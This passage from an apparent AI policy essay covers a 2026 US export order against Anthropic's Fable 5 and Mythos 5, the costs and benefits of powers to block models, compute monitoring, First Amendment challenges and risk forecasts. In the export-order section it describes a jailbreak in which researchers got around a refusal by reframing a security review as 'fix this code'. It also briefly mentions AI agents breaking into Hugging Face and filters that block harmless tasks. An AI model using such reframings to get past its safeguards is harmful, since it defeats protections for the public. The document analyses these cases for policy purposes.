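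Neither rule fits the case well. Fable's users sent requests to Anthropic's computers and got answers, but the model never left those computers. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought Commerce had none. The second rule also concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's order covered foreigners from every country, including allies. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

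News agencies described the letter's reasons differently. Reuters reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Bloomberg's report, carried by The Straits Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, said he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both could be right if he named the legal ground but not the facts behind it. Anthropic also complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter contained no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

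The order followed the Amazon researchers' report on a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration's account comes mostly from unnamed officials. One blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling vulnerabilities, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Others told Axios that Anthropic had launched Fable 5 without waiting for the review body that Trump's voluntary testing scheme was to set up, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. The Geek's *US Authorities Demand That Anthropic Close All Ways Around Fable 5's Restrictions*, a Russian summary of a *Wired* article, adds that the National Security Agency (NSA) had confirmed the jailbreak.

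| Question | Administration officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a bypass? | Yes, the NSA confirmed it | Possibly, but a narrow one |
| How serious was it? | Serious enough that they saw no point in debating it | It found minor flaws that other public models could also find |
| Should Fable 5 have launched? | Not before the new review body existed | Officials had helped test it, and a person close to the company says they approved the release |
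| What should happen next? | Anthropic should search for jailbreaks itself and report them | The models should return, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak |

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the Amazon report, gave the clearest description of the technique. The researchers took code with known flaws, added code with flaws they had planted, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security issues. When it refused, they asked it to "fix this code" and turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs through a series of manual steps. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *The Once And Future Fable #3* and concludes that there was no jailbreak.

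That goes a little too far. Fable 5 refused one request and then gave similar information in response to another, which is a mild bypass. The main disagreement was about how much harm the bypass could do. More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed a letter supporting Anthropic's view that other models could do the same work. Unless the NSA knows something it hasn't published, the evidence on this point favours Anthropic.

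On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. His letter did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June, after a review, Commerce lifted the controls on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter.

The order continued to affect the product after it ended. Anthropic admitted that its safeguards also block some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous. In *Fable is Back*, Alberto blames the government for this extra caution and expects more of it in future models. If a company keeps a stricter filter to stay on good terms with officials, it has no order to challenge in court.

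On the public evidence, the order looks more like an error than a punishment. Officials had a real report, met Anthropic's staff almost every day and dropped the controls after 18 days. But the quarrel over the Pentagon gave them a possible motive, and outsiders can't rule out punishment because officials never published their evidence.

### Why both sides cite the case

Opponents of regulation say the June order shows how officials will use a power to block models. With a single letter, based on an untested reading of export law, officials took a product away from a very large number of people without a hearing. Opponents argue that if officials went that far when their authority was doubtful, they would go further under a law that clearly allowed it.

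Supporters reply that the government can already block a model in practice, so refusing to pass a law only leaves that power without rules. Anthropic took this view in its statement objecting to the order, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Mowshowitz thinks the White House needs to be able to take a model offline and deserves some deference in an emergency, but that it had no good reason to take one offline in June.

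Some of the damage also came from using the wrong law. The problem was a weakness in a filter, but export controls work by restricting foreigners. A law written for AI could have let officials order Anthropic to block the technique while the rest of the model kept running.

However, a new law would not automatically remove the government's existing power. Anthony Cimino of Anthropic said that the court process in the company's leaked draft bill would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. An official who lost in court under the new law could send another letter like Lutnick's. The supporters' reply holds only if Congress also limits the use of export controls to shut down models inside the United States.

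### Cato's conditions and the reply

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has pressed for such limits. In October, Londono warned in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that the government's power to sanction AI companies "faces few clear limits". After the election, he argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that a blocking power should have a clear threshold for its use, a role for a judge, and limits on officials' discretion.

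The June order would have failed all three. Commerce had published no standard for how serious a jailbreak must be, no judge approved the order, and Lutnick could keep it in force "until further notice".

The conditions have drawbacks too. A precise threshold may leave out a danger that lawmakers did not foresee. Tight limits on discretion might stop an official from choosing a mild measure, such as slowing a model down instead of shutting it off. People disagree most about the judge's role, because it matters a great deal whether the judge acts before or after the model goes offline.

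Mowshowitz wants officials to act first and argue later. He says the government can already do this, but only in an improvised way, which damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology in the Fable case. He would prefer a formal power that companies could quickly challenge in court, though he takes the risk of abuse seriously, "especially abuse of threats".

Freedom Bunker reports that before the election, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a similar bipartisan bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies contest the decision in federal court. In the House, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to throttle, suspend or shut down an AI product.

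### When to block, and how much a judge helps

Some simple arithmetic shows how the honesty of officials affects the case for a blocking power. If blocking a model removes the danger completely, the probability *q* in the earlier inequality falls to zero. An honest official should then block when the expected harm is larger than the cost of blocking:

*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose the disaster would cost $10 billion and blocking the model would cost its users and developer $100 million. The official should then block the model if the probability of disaster is above 1%. At 2%, the expected harm is $200 million, so blocking has a net benefit of $100 million. At 0.5%, the expected harm is only $50 million, so blocking results in a net loss of $50 million. An official who mistakes 0.5% for 2% would make the wrong decision in good faith. The dispute about Fable 5 was largely about how high this probability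 was.

Now suppose that a share *b* of all blocking orders comes from officials who know the model is safe and want to punish its developer. Each of these orders costs the same $100 million, plus another $300 million because other companies become afraid to offend the government. If the honest orders are each worth $100 million, the average order is worth, in millions of dollars,

100(1 − *b*) − 400*b* = 100 − 500*b*

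This falls below zero when more than 20% of orders are in bad faith, and the country is then better off without the power.

Court review can change this result. Suppose a judge reviews every order within two weeks while the model stays offline, and lifts 90% of the bad-faith orders, each of which has done $50 million of damage by then. The judge also wrongly lifts 10% of the honest orders, which then achieve nothing. The average order is worth 90 − 175*b* million dollars, so the power is worth having as long as fewer than about 51% of orders are in bad faith.

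The law could instead require the judge's approval first. The same judge would then stop 90% of the bad-faith orders before they did any damage. But if a quarter of the expected harm from dangerous models happens while officials wait for a ruling, the average order is worth 45 − 85*b*.

| Share of orders in bad faith | No judge | Judge reviews afterwards | Judge approves first |
|---|---|---|---|
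| 0% | $100 million | $90 million | $45 million |
| 10% | $50 million | $72.5 million | $36.5 million |
| 30% | −$50 million | $37.5 million | $19.5 million |
| 50% | −$150 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

With these invented numbers, a quick review afterwards does better than prior approval unless at least half of all orders are in bad faith. Prior approval would do better if disasters developed slowly, because waiting would do less harm.

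The result depends heavily on how sceptical the judge is, and judges often defer to the government on national security. If the judge lifts only 30% of the bad-faith orders, the power stops being worthwhile at about 23%, hardly better than with no judge. Court review also does nothing about threats, since a company that gives in after a phone call never goes to court.

People who fear very large disasters will find this too cautious. If the expected harm from a dangerous model is $10 billion instead of $200 million, the power is worth having even without a judge, unless more than about 96% of orders are in bad faith. But an abusive government might also use its control of AI to stay in office permanently, in which case $300 million is much too low an estimate of the damage from an abuse. People who mainly fear AI and people who mainly fear the state therefore can't settle their disagreement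 with these numbers.

### Identity checks, chip tracking and training reports

Officials can't stop a dangerous training run unless they know it exists. Privacy advocates worry that the systems for detecting training runs will collect far more data than they need. The three main proposals differ in what data would be collected.

| Measure | Data collected | Narrower design |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Check only customers who rent enormous amounts of computing |
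| Chip location tracking | Where each chip is, and possibly who owns it | Confirm only the country, with no remote off switch |
| Monitoring of large training runs | Amount of computing, test results, and in stricter versions code and training data | Verify the size and type of run without copying the data |

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. A company can't know which customers are foreign without checking all of them. The Fable order created the same problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they need controls to determine the nationality of AI users, including employees who use a model through another firm's software.

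The privacy risk grows when a company stores identities alongside conversations. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. If it also had to hold their passport details, a government could use a legal demand to find out who had asked about abortion, immigration or a protest.

A high threshold would avoid most of this. Renting enough chips to perform 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million, assuming $2 an hour for a chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Students and small businesses would never come close. The cloud company could keep the records itself and hand them over only with a court order. For rules that depend on nationality, a third party could check a customer's passport once and issue a digital credential that proves citizenship without revealing the customer's name.

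Chip tracking is meant to catch smuggling. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China. One tracking method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the answer to make a chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer.

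Tracking the location of AI chips reveals almost nothing about individuals if it covers only data-centre chips, and it does not record what a chip computes. It also does not detect a Chinese company renting a chip in Malaysia over the internet. The main fear is that the government will later demand more from the same system. Software that reports a chip's location could also let someone switch the chip off, and Nvidia objected in 2025 to building kill switches or back doors into its products.

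A government can monitor training runs simply by having companies fill out a form. A 2023 order by President Biden required companies to report training runs that used more than 10^26 operations, along with the results of their safety tests, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. A company could lie on the form, so inspectors might want to see its code and data, which can include trade secrets and personal information.

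The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a less intrusive check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, chips would occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of the model's parameters. The developer would later describe the run to inspectors, who would repeat small parts of it in a secure facility and see whether the fingerprints matched. The data could stay under the developer's control. The design still needs much more engineering, and inspectors would also have to know where the large clusters of chips are.

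A few dozen companies train models large enough to be a concern, so the government could monitor them without monitoring the public. Congress could keep the programme that narrow by setting the size threshold in law, forbidding officials to use the data for other purposes and having the programme expire unless Congress votes to renew it.

### Policing a global pause

Monitoring is harder to keep narrow if the goal is to stop AI development everywhere. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would pause the training of systems above 10^25 operations until a federal review process was running, and ban superintelligence permanently. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban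 Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objects that the bill "envisions comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation".

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that some technologies would require very intrusive policing. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been good or mixed, but one day humanity might draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from simple materials. If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, there would be about 8,000 attackers in the world, and police who caught 99% of them would miss 80.

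Bostrom concludes that a civilisation in this position could survive only with extremely effective policing, and with enough global governance to cover every country. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that software and human officers monitor for signs of a forbidden weapon. He thinks the possibility of a black ball is a reason to develop the capacity for this system, but he doesn't recommend building it now, and he acknowledges that an oppressive government could abuse it.

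In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that past totalitarian governments weakened partly because their people and leaders could see freer and richer countries elsewhere. A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours, so it might last indefinitely. That would count as an existential risk, even though humanity would survive. The case for resilience applies here too, since vaccines, screening and secure software could turn some apparent black balls into ordinary dangers without monitoring everyone.

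Unlike Bostrom's easily made nuclear weapon, frontier AI currently takes thousands of specialised chips to train. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Suppose the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, close to what Epoch AI has estimated for language models. The table starts from a model that needs 10^25 operations and is based on chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

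| Years after the pause begins | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips needed to train it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | About 2,900 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | About 320 |
| 5 | 4 × 10^22 | About 12 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^20 | 1, in about five days |

At first, inspectors would need to watch only large data centres. After five years, they would have to look for a dozen chips, which could fit in a cupboard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty would require monitoring of clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, so it would not cover a cluster that small.

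The treaty therefore restricts research into better training methods too. A pause would slow that research anyway, since testing new methods takes a lot of computing. But enforcing a ban on research is much more intrusive than counting chips, because inspectors would have to know what scientists are working on and what they tell each other. A two-year pause probably would not need such a ban, since a violator would still need hundreds of chips at the end of it. An indefinite pause probably would, unless governments also collected most of the existing chips and controlled the factories that make new ones.

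## The argument that AI safety rules restrict speech

A ban on research into better training methods would limit what scientists may publish as well as what they may build. In the United States, this could conflict with the First Amendment, which forbids the government to restrict freedom of speech. Critics also cite the First Amendment against milder rules, such as a duty to publish a safety plan. This objection differs from a complaint about cost because a court can block a law that violates the First Amendment even if the law would do far more good than harm.

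People who say that AI rules restrict speech can mean any of four things:

- Code and weights: a model's source code and weights are speech, so the government can't stop a developer from publishing them.
- Design choices: a developer expresses itself when it chooses training data, instructions and filters, so the government can't dictate those choices.
- Output: the text a model produces is speech.
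- Users' rights: people have a right to receive that text, whoever or whatever produced it.

A rule can affect one of these and leave the others alone.

| Rule | Code and weights | Design choices | Output | Users' rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing a model's weights | Yes | No | No | Only for users who need their own copy |
| Duty to retrain a model so that it discriminates less | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
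| Ban on chatbots flattering children | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order to shut down a model | No | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to publish a safety plan | No | No | No | No |

Although the duty to publish a safety plan involves none of the four claims, it requires the company itself to speak, and the First Amendment limits compelled speech as well as censorship.

### Code and weights

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the State Department refused him permission under its export rules. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that source code is speech because programmers use it to express ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government let Bernstein publish before the judges ruled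 again. The opinion has no legal force, though other courts often cite it.

A court may accept that code is speech and still restrict it. In 2001 the Second Circuit agreed that the First Amendment covered a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing the program because the order targeted what it did.

Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that a programmer can read source code, but even an expert can't read a list of billions of numbers. He considers whether weights deserve protection as scientific data, and replies that people mainly use them to make a computer do something. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 article about SB 1047, adds that a training process,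 not a person, produces the weights. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also argue against protection.

Publishing model weights has some scientific value because researchers learn from them. But Rozenshtein quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr's reply to this kind of argument, that handing someone a padlock is also a good way to explain how it works. Almost everything would count as speech if that were enough to make the padlock speech.

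The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented Bernstein, applied the argument that code is speech to the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The comparison is loose, because Bernstein wanted to publish his code, while Anthropic keeps its weights secret. EFF also argued that free expression now requires access to such tools, which fits the case better because the controls cut off users. EFF accepts that the cyber risks may eventually justify limited rules, but wants them to be rational and evenhanded.

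### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The main ruling on model output came from a wrongful death suit. A Florida mother sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son killed himself, alleging that conversations with one of its chatbots, modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, had caused his death. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds and compared the chatbot to a character in a video game, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

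On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". She also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, the Free Speech Center reported.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, filed a brief arguing that Conway had broken with a long tradition of protecting new media. FIRE argues that the developer and the user both express themselves through a chatbot, the developer by designing it and the user by writing prompts. It doesn't claim that machines have rights. The TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued the opposite in its own brief, saying that a model generates text by statistical methods and has no intention to express anything.

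Both accounts have trouble with ordinary examples. The Lawfare article notes that ChatGPT might name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI and the user disagreed, so it is hard to say whose opinion that is. But if output has no protection, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise the governor. The Lawfare article agrees that a court should strike down such a law. It treats AI as a tool for expression, which gets some protection but less than speech itself. Relying on users' rights gives a similar result without anyone having to decide who is speaking.

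According to midwesterncitizen in *When Chatbots Talk*, the parties have settled this case and similar suits in four states. An appeals court will therefore probably never review Conway's ruling, which doesn't bind other judges.

### The tests courts apply

A law that regulates speech can still be lawful if the government has a good enough reason for it. Courts use three main tests to judge such laws. The descriptions below follow *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026).

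| Test | When it usually applies | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Rules that depend on what someone says | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule | The law falls |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech, and rules aimed at conduct that also affect speech | A substantial interest and a rule that restricts little more than it needs to | Uncertain |
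| *Zauderer* review | Factual disclosures in commerce | A reasonable link to a substantial interest and no undue burden | The law survives |

The most lenient test for required disclosures comes from *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no fee" terms to disclose that losing clients might still owe court costs. To qualify for this test, a disclosure has to be "purely factual and uncontroversial".

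Courts have since made that condition harder to meet. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made crisis pregnancy centres tell clients about state services, including abortion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handle hate speech, misinformation and similar content. Disputed science can also count as controversy. Courts have rejected mandatory cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger, although the Ninth Circuit let a city require warnings about radiation from mobile phones.

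### xAI's suits against three states

xAI has made speech claims against three state AI laws. None of the laws is about catastrophic risk, but the rulings could affect laws that are.

| State | Law | xAI's speech claim | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | AI Act of 2024, on discrimination | Building a model is expressive, and the state would force xAI to change it | Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before any ruling |
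| California | AB 2013, on summaries of training data | Compelled speech | Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026, with no decision by 28 November |
| Minnesota | HF 1606, on fake nude images | Overbroad restriction based on content | Eighth Circuit paused the law on 2 October 2026 |

xAI's suit against Colorado relied on the second claim, about design. xAI called developing a model an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The company cited two Supreme Court cases. In *303 Creative* (2023), the Court held that Colorado couldn't make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a platform's selection of posts as expression.

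xAI also accused Colorado of favouring one viewpoint, because the law exempted efforts to increase diversity, as PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* reports. This argument works better for a chatbot that discusses politics than for software that scores job applicants. An employer can't defend a discriminatory hiring decision as speech, and a judge might see the software's score the same way. For now, an order that both sides agreed to keeps the attorney general from enforcing the replacement law, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026).

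The California case matters more for safety rules because AB 2013 is a transparency law. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. But he was reluctant to extend *Zauderer* so far beyond misleading advertising, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He warned that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning later.

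The free speech movement is split over the case. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* announces a brief supporting California, which argues that transparency laws help users make informed decisions. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI at the November hearing and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate. Questions at a hearing are only a rough guide to the decision, and the court had not ruled by late November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

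The Minnesota law bans tools that let users create realistic nude images from an ordinary photo of an identifiable person. xAI called it an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether the speech claim was likely to succeed. The Eighth Circuit then paused the law in a one-sentence order without giving reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*, so the order reveals almost nothing about how the court sees AI and speech. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), though unsympathetic to Musk and "nudify" apps, also says the law is too broad.

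### Safety plans and incident reports

Supporters of SB 53 can say that requiring developers to publish a safety framework is ordinary regulation, since companies already have to disclose many facts about their products. The judges in *X Corp.* suggested that a state may require a company to publish policies it already has, and SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework. The duty to follow the framework regulates what the company does, so it raises little concern about speech.

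Two features of the law help a challenger:

- The public summaries of risk assessments contain judgments as well as facts. The Ninth Circuit blocked another California law partly because it made online services "opine" on risks to children.
- The link to commerce is weaker than in AB 2013. A buyer may choose a model partly by its training data, but few choose one by how likely it is to help a stranger build a weapon.

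If a court decided that the framework wasn't commercial speech, it would probably apply strict scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is clearly a compelling interest, so the parties would argue over whether the requirement is narrowly tailored. The developer could say that a confidential report to the state would protect people just as well. California could answer that outside experts can't check a plan they haven't seen. The framework probably has a good chance under the two lighter tests, but its chances under strict scrutiny are much less certain.

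Rules requiring incident reports are easier to defend because a developer tells an agency what happened and when, much as a factory reports an injury, and doesn't have to tell the public anything. The state can make these rules more defensible by asking for facts, such as which systems an agent entered, instead of asking whether the company's safeguards were inadequate. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly suggest that public disclosure rules ask for facts, connect them to a product and avoid the government's own view of a disputed issue.

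### Blocking a model that explains weapons

Suppose officials block a model because it can tell users how to make a biological weapon. If the model's output is speech, the order restricts it based on its content, and courts normally apply strict scrutiny to such restrictions. The order would also look like a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens and which courts view with special suspicion. It would block all lawful conversations with the model as well as the dangerous ones.

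The Lawfare article replies that such an order targets a dangerous function. A ban on outdoor fires during a drought doesn't violate the First Amendment, even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. A model that designs a virus is dangerous because the virus would work, even if the design arrives as text. On this view, a court should apply intermediate scrutiny at most. The article adds that the Supreme Court lets governments restrict speech that forms part of a crime or materially helps foreign terrorists.

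Those exceptions don't fit perfectly, because they usually involve people who know whom or what they are helping. A developer with millions of users doesn't know which of them wants a weapon. The reply about function is therefore stronger than the one about crime, though a judge would still ask whether a narrower order would be enough.

As a hypothetical example of tailoring, suppose users seek help with a weapon in 100 of 10 million conversations. A filter stops 99 of them and wrongly refuses one in every 1,000 lawful conversations, or about 10,000. Shutting the model down would stop the one remaining dangerous conversation, but it would also end nearly 10 million lawful ones. The shutdown may still be justified if that one conversation would probably lead to a pandemic, but it almost certainly isn't if the user could find the same answer in a library. The least-restrictive-measure rule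 in California's November recommendations would help officials defend an order in court.

The speech argument is much weaker when a model acts instead of explaining. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used code and messages, but breaking into a computer is still a crime when it is done that way. A developer could still object if officials blocked its model to punish the company for its opinions, because retaliating against a company for its own statements violates the First Amendment whether or not the model's output is speech.

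### FIRE's case against SB 1119

The speech objection is stronger against rules about particular things a chatbot may say. The best example is California's SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, whose main duties begin on 1 July 2027. Operators of companion chatbots must take reasonable measures to stop them from doing certain things when talking with minors, such as encouraging suicide or drug use, claiming to be human, or using "excessive praise or flattery". By default, a minor's chatbot must not remember conversations or send push notifications, and must limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day.

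In November 2026 FIRE criticised the law on several grounds:

- Nobody can say exactly how much praise is excessive, so companies will suppress lawful speech to be safe.
- Rules on memory, notifications and time limits replace the developer's editorial choices with the government's.
- Minors have a right to receive information too.
- An operator must either rely on an age signal from the user's device or treat every adult like a child.

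FIRE relies mainly on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that protecting children doesn't give a state "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed".

Some of SB 1119's rules would probably survive a First Amendment challenge better than others. The flattery rule is vague and depends on content, so it is easy to challenge. A two-hour limit applies whatever the chatbot says, so a court might use intermediate scrutiny. A rule against telling a child that a machine is human looks more like a ban on deception than a restriction on ideas. The strength of FIRE's objection about anonymity depends on how devices check ages, since typing in a birth date reveals much less than uploading a passport. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas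 law requiring age checks on pornography sites, but that law covered material the state may keep from children.

The three legislators who wrote the law said it would give children using chatbots the most comprehensive protection in the country, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. The industry groups named in a California State Assembly analysis objected mostly to burdensome duties, duplication and costs for start-ups. They may raise the speech argument later, since a court can't strike down a law just because it is expensive to follow.

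### What no court has settled

Several important questions are still open:

- No appeals court has decided whether publishing weights is speech, or whether a chatbot's output is.
- Courts disagree about whether *Zauderer* covers disclosures that don't correct misleading advertising, and the Supreme Court hasn't resolved this.
- No court has decided whether a frontier safety framework is commercial speech.
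- Nobody knows whether judges would treat a blocked model more like a banned book or a recalled product.

The Ninth Circuit's decision on AB 2013 may help answer the questions about disclosure. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could endanger existing and future transparency laws. A narrow ruling might do little to clarify SB 53's status, and neither ruling would settle the questions about weights or blocked models.

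### Outside the United States

The First Amendment limits only American governments, and most other democracies protect speech less absolutely. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are necessary for aims such as public safety and health. A European court would still ask whether blocking a model was proportionate, so the argument about tailoring would apply there, although the three American tests would not. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. If xAI defeated California's law, it would still have to publish a similar document for any general-purpose model it sold in the EU.

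## The argument that the danger is unproven and existing law is enough

A state that defends a restriction on speech in court has to show that the danger is serious. Many critics would demand similar proof for every AI safety rule, whether or not it affects speech. They often add that courts and agencies already have the power to deal with any harm that occurs.

This objection combines three claims, and a person can accept one and reject the others:

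- An AI catastrophe is improbable.
- Nobody can estimate its probability well enough to guide policy.
- Present law can handle whatever danger is real.

Some of these combinations are awkward, however. Someone who thinks the probability is unknowable has no good reason to be sure it is tiny.

### Whether catastrophe is improbable

In September 2026 Trump called warnings about the dangers of AI a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a more careful argument on the Lex Fridman podcast. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments from the show into their premises. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulation by other AI systems, much as spam filters block junk mail. He also argues that countermeasures have followed earlier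 breakthroughs, and that new methods spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage.

This argument depends on early failures being small enough to learn from. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist in the same analysis, denies that they will be. He thinks people would get no second chance after losing control of a superintelligence.

In a months-long forecasting tournament in late 2022, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who usually have training in forecasting methods, gave a median of 0.38%. Even 0.38% of eight billion people is about 30 million expected deaths, so a low probability alone does not show that safety rules waste money. A critic would also have to show that the rules would barely reduce the risk, or that the forecasts are worthless.

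### Narayanan and Kapoor on risk estimates

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the view that the forecasts can't support policy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A government should not limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. If it relies on a probability, it needs a justification that could persuade a sceptic.
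2. There are only three ways to justify a probability: similar past cases, a reliable theory, or the judgment of a forecaster.
3. There are no similar cases. An insurer can study thousands of drivers, but nothing like human extinction from AI has ever happened.
4. There is no reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because impacts follow physical regularities, while AI risk depends on future technology and how people govern it.
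5. Forecasters' judgments vary enormously, and nobody can tell from their track records whose judgment to trust on extinction.
6. The estimates therefore can't justify costly restrictions, such as limits on publishing open-weight models.

The tournament supports the point about disagreement. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. These estimates differ by a factor of at least 100, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

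Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why track records don't help in judging forecasts of rare events. One forecaster always knows the true probability. Another gives the same forecasts, except that she never goes below 1%, so she badly exaggerates rare dangers. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she is worse.

That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. A more direct test is much easier. If she gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and her estimates are right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens. So people can detect exaggeration about rare events in general. But good forecasts about 300 storms or bankruptcies would still be weak evidence of her skill at predicting AI, so the premise about similar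 cases matters more.

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal supports the premise that the danger is unproven. An estimate of extinction risk based on the deaths AI has caused so far would probably be very low, but it would describe today's AI, while people mainly worry about future systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to join the communities that make these forecasts. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages an uncertain forecaster to guess high.

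An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can check who was right. This works better for forecasts of AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept, than for forecasts of extinction. A reader of their essay raised a harder problem. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate that risk.

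Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a political principle rather than a finding about AI. Somebody who thinks AI companies are imposing a risk on everyone else could just as reasonably put the burden on the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act, and they favour policies that would help even if the existential risk were negligible.

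### Act now or wait a year

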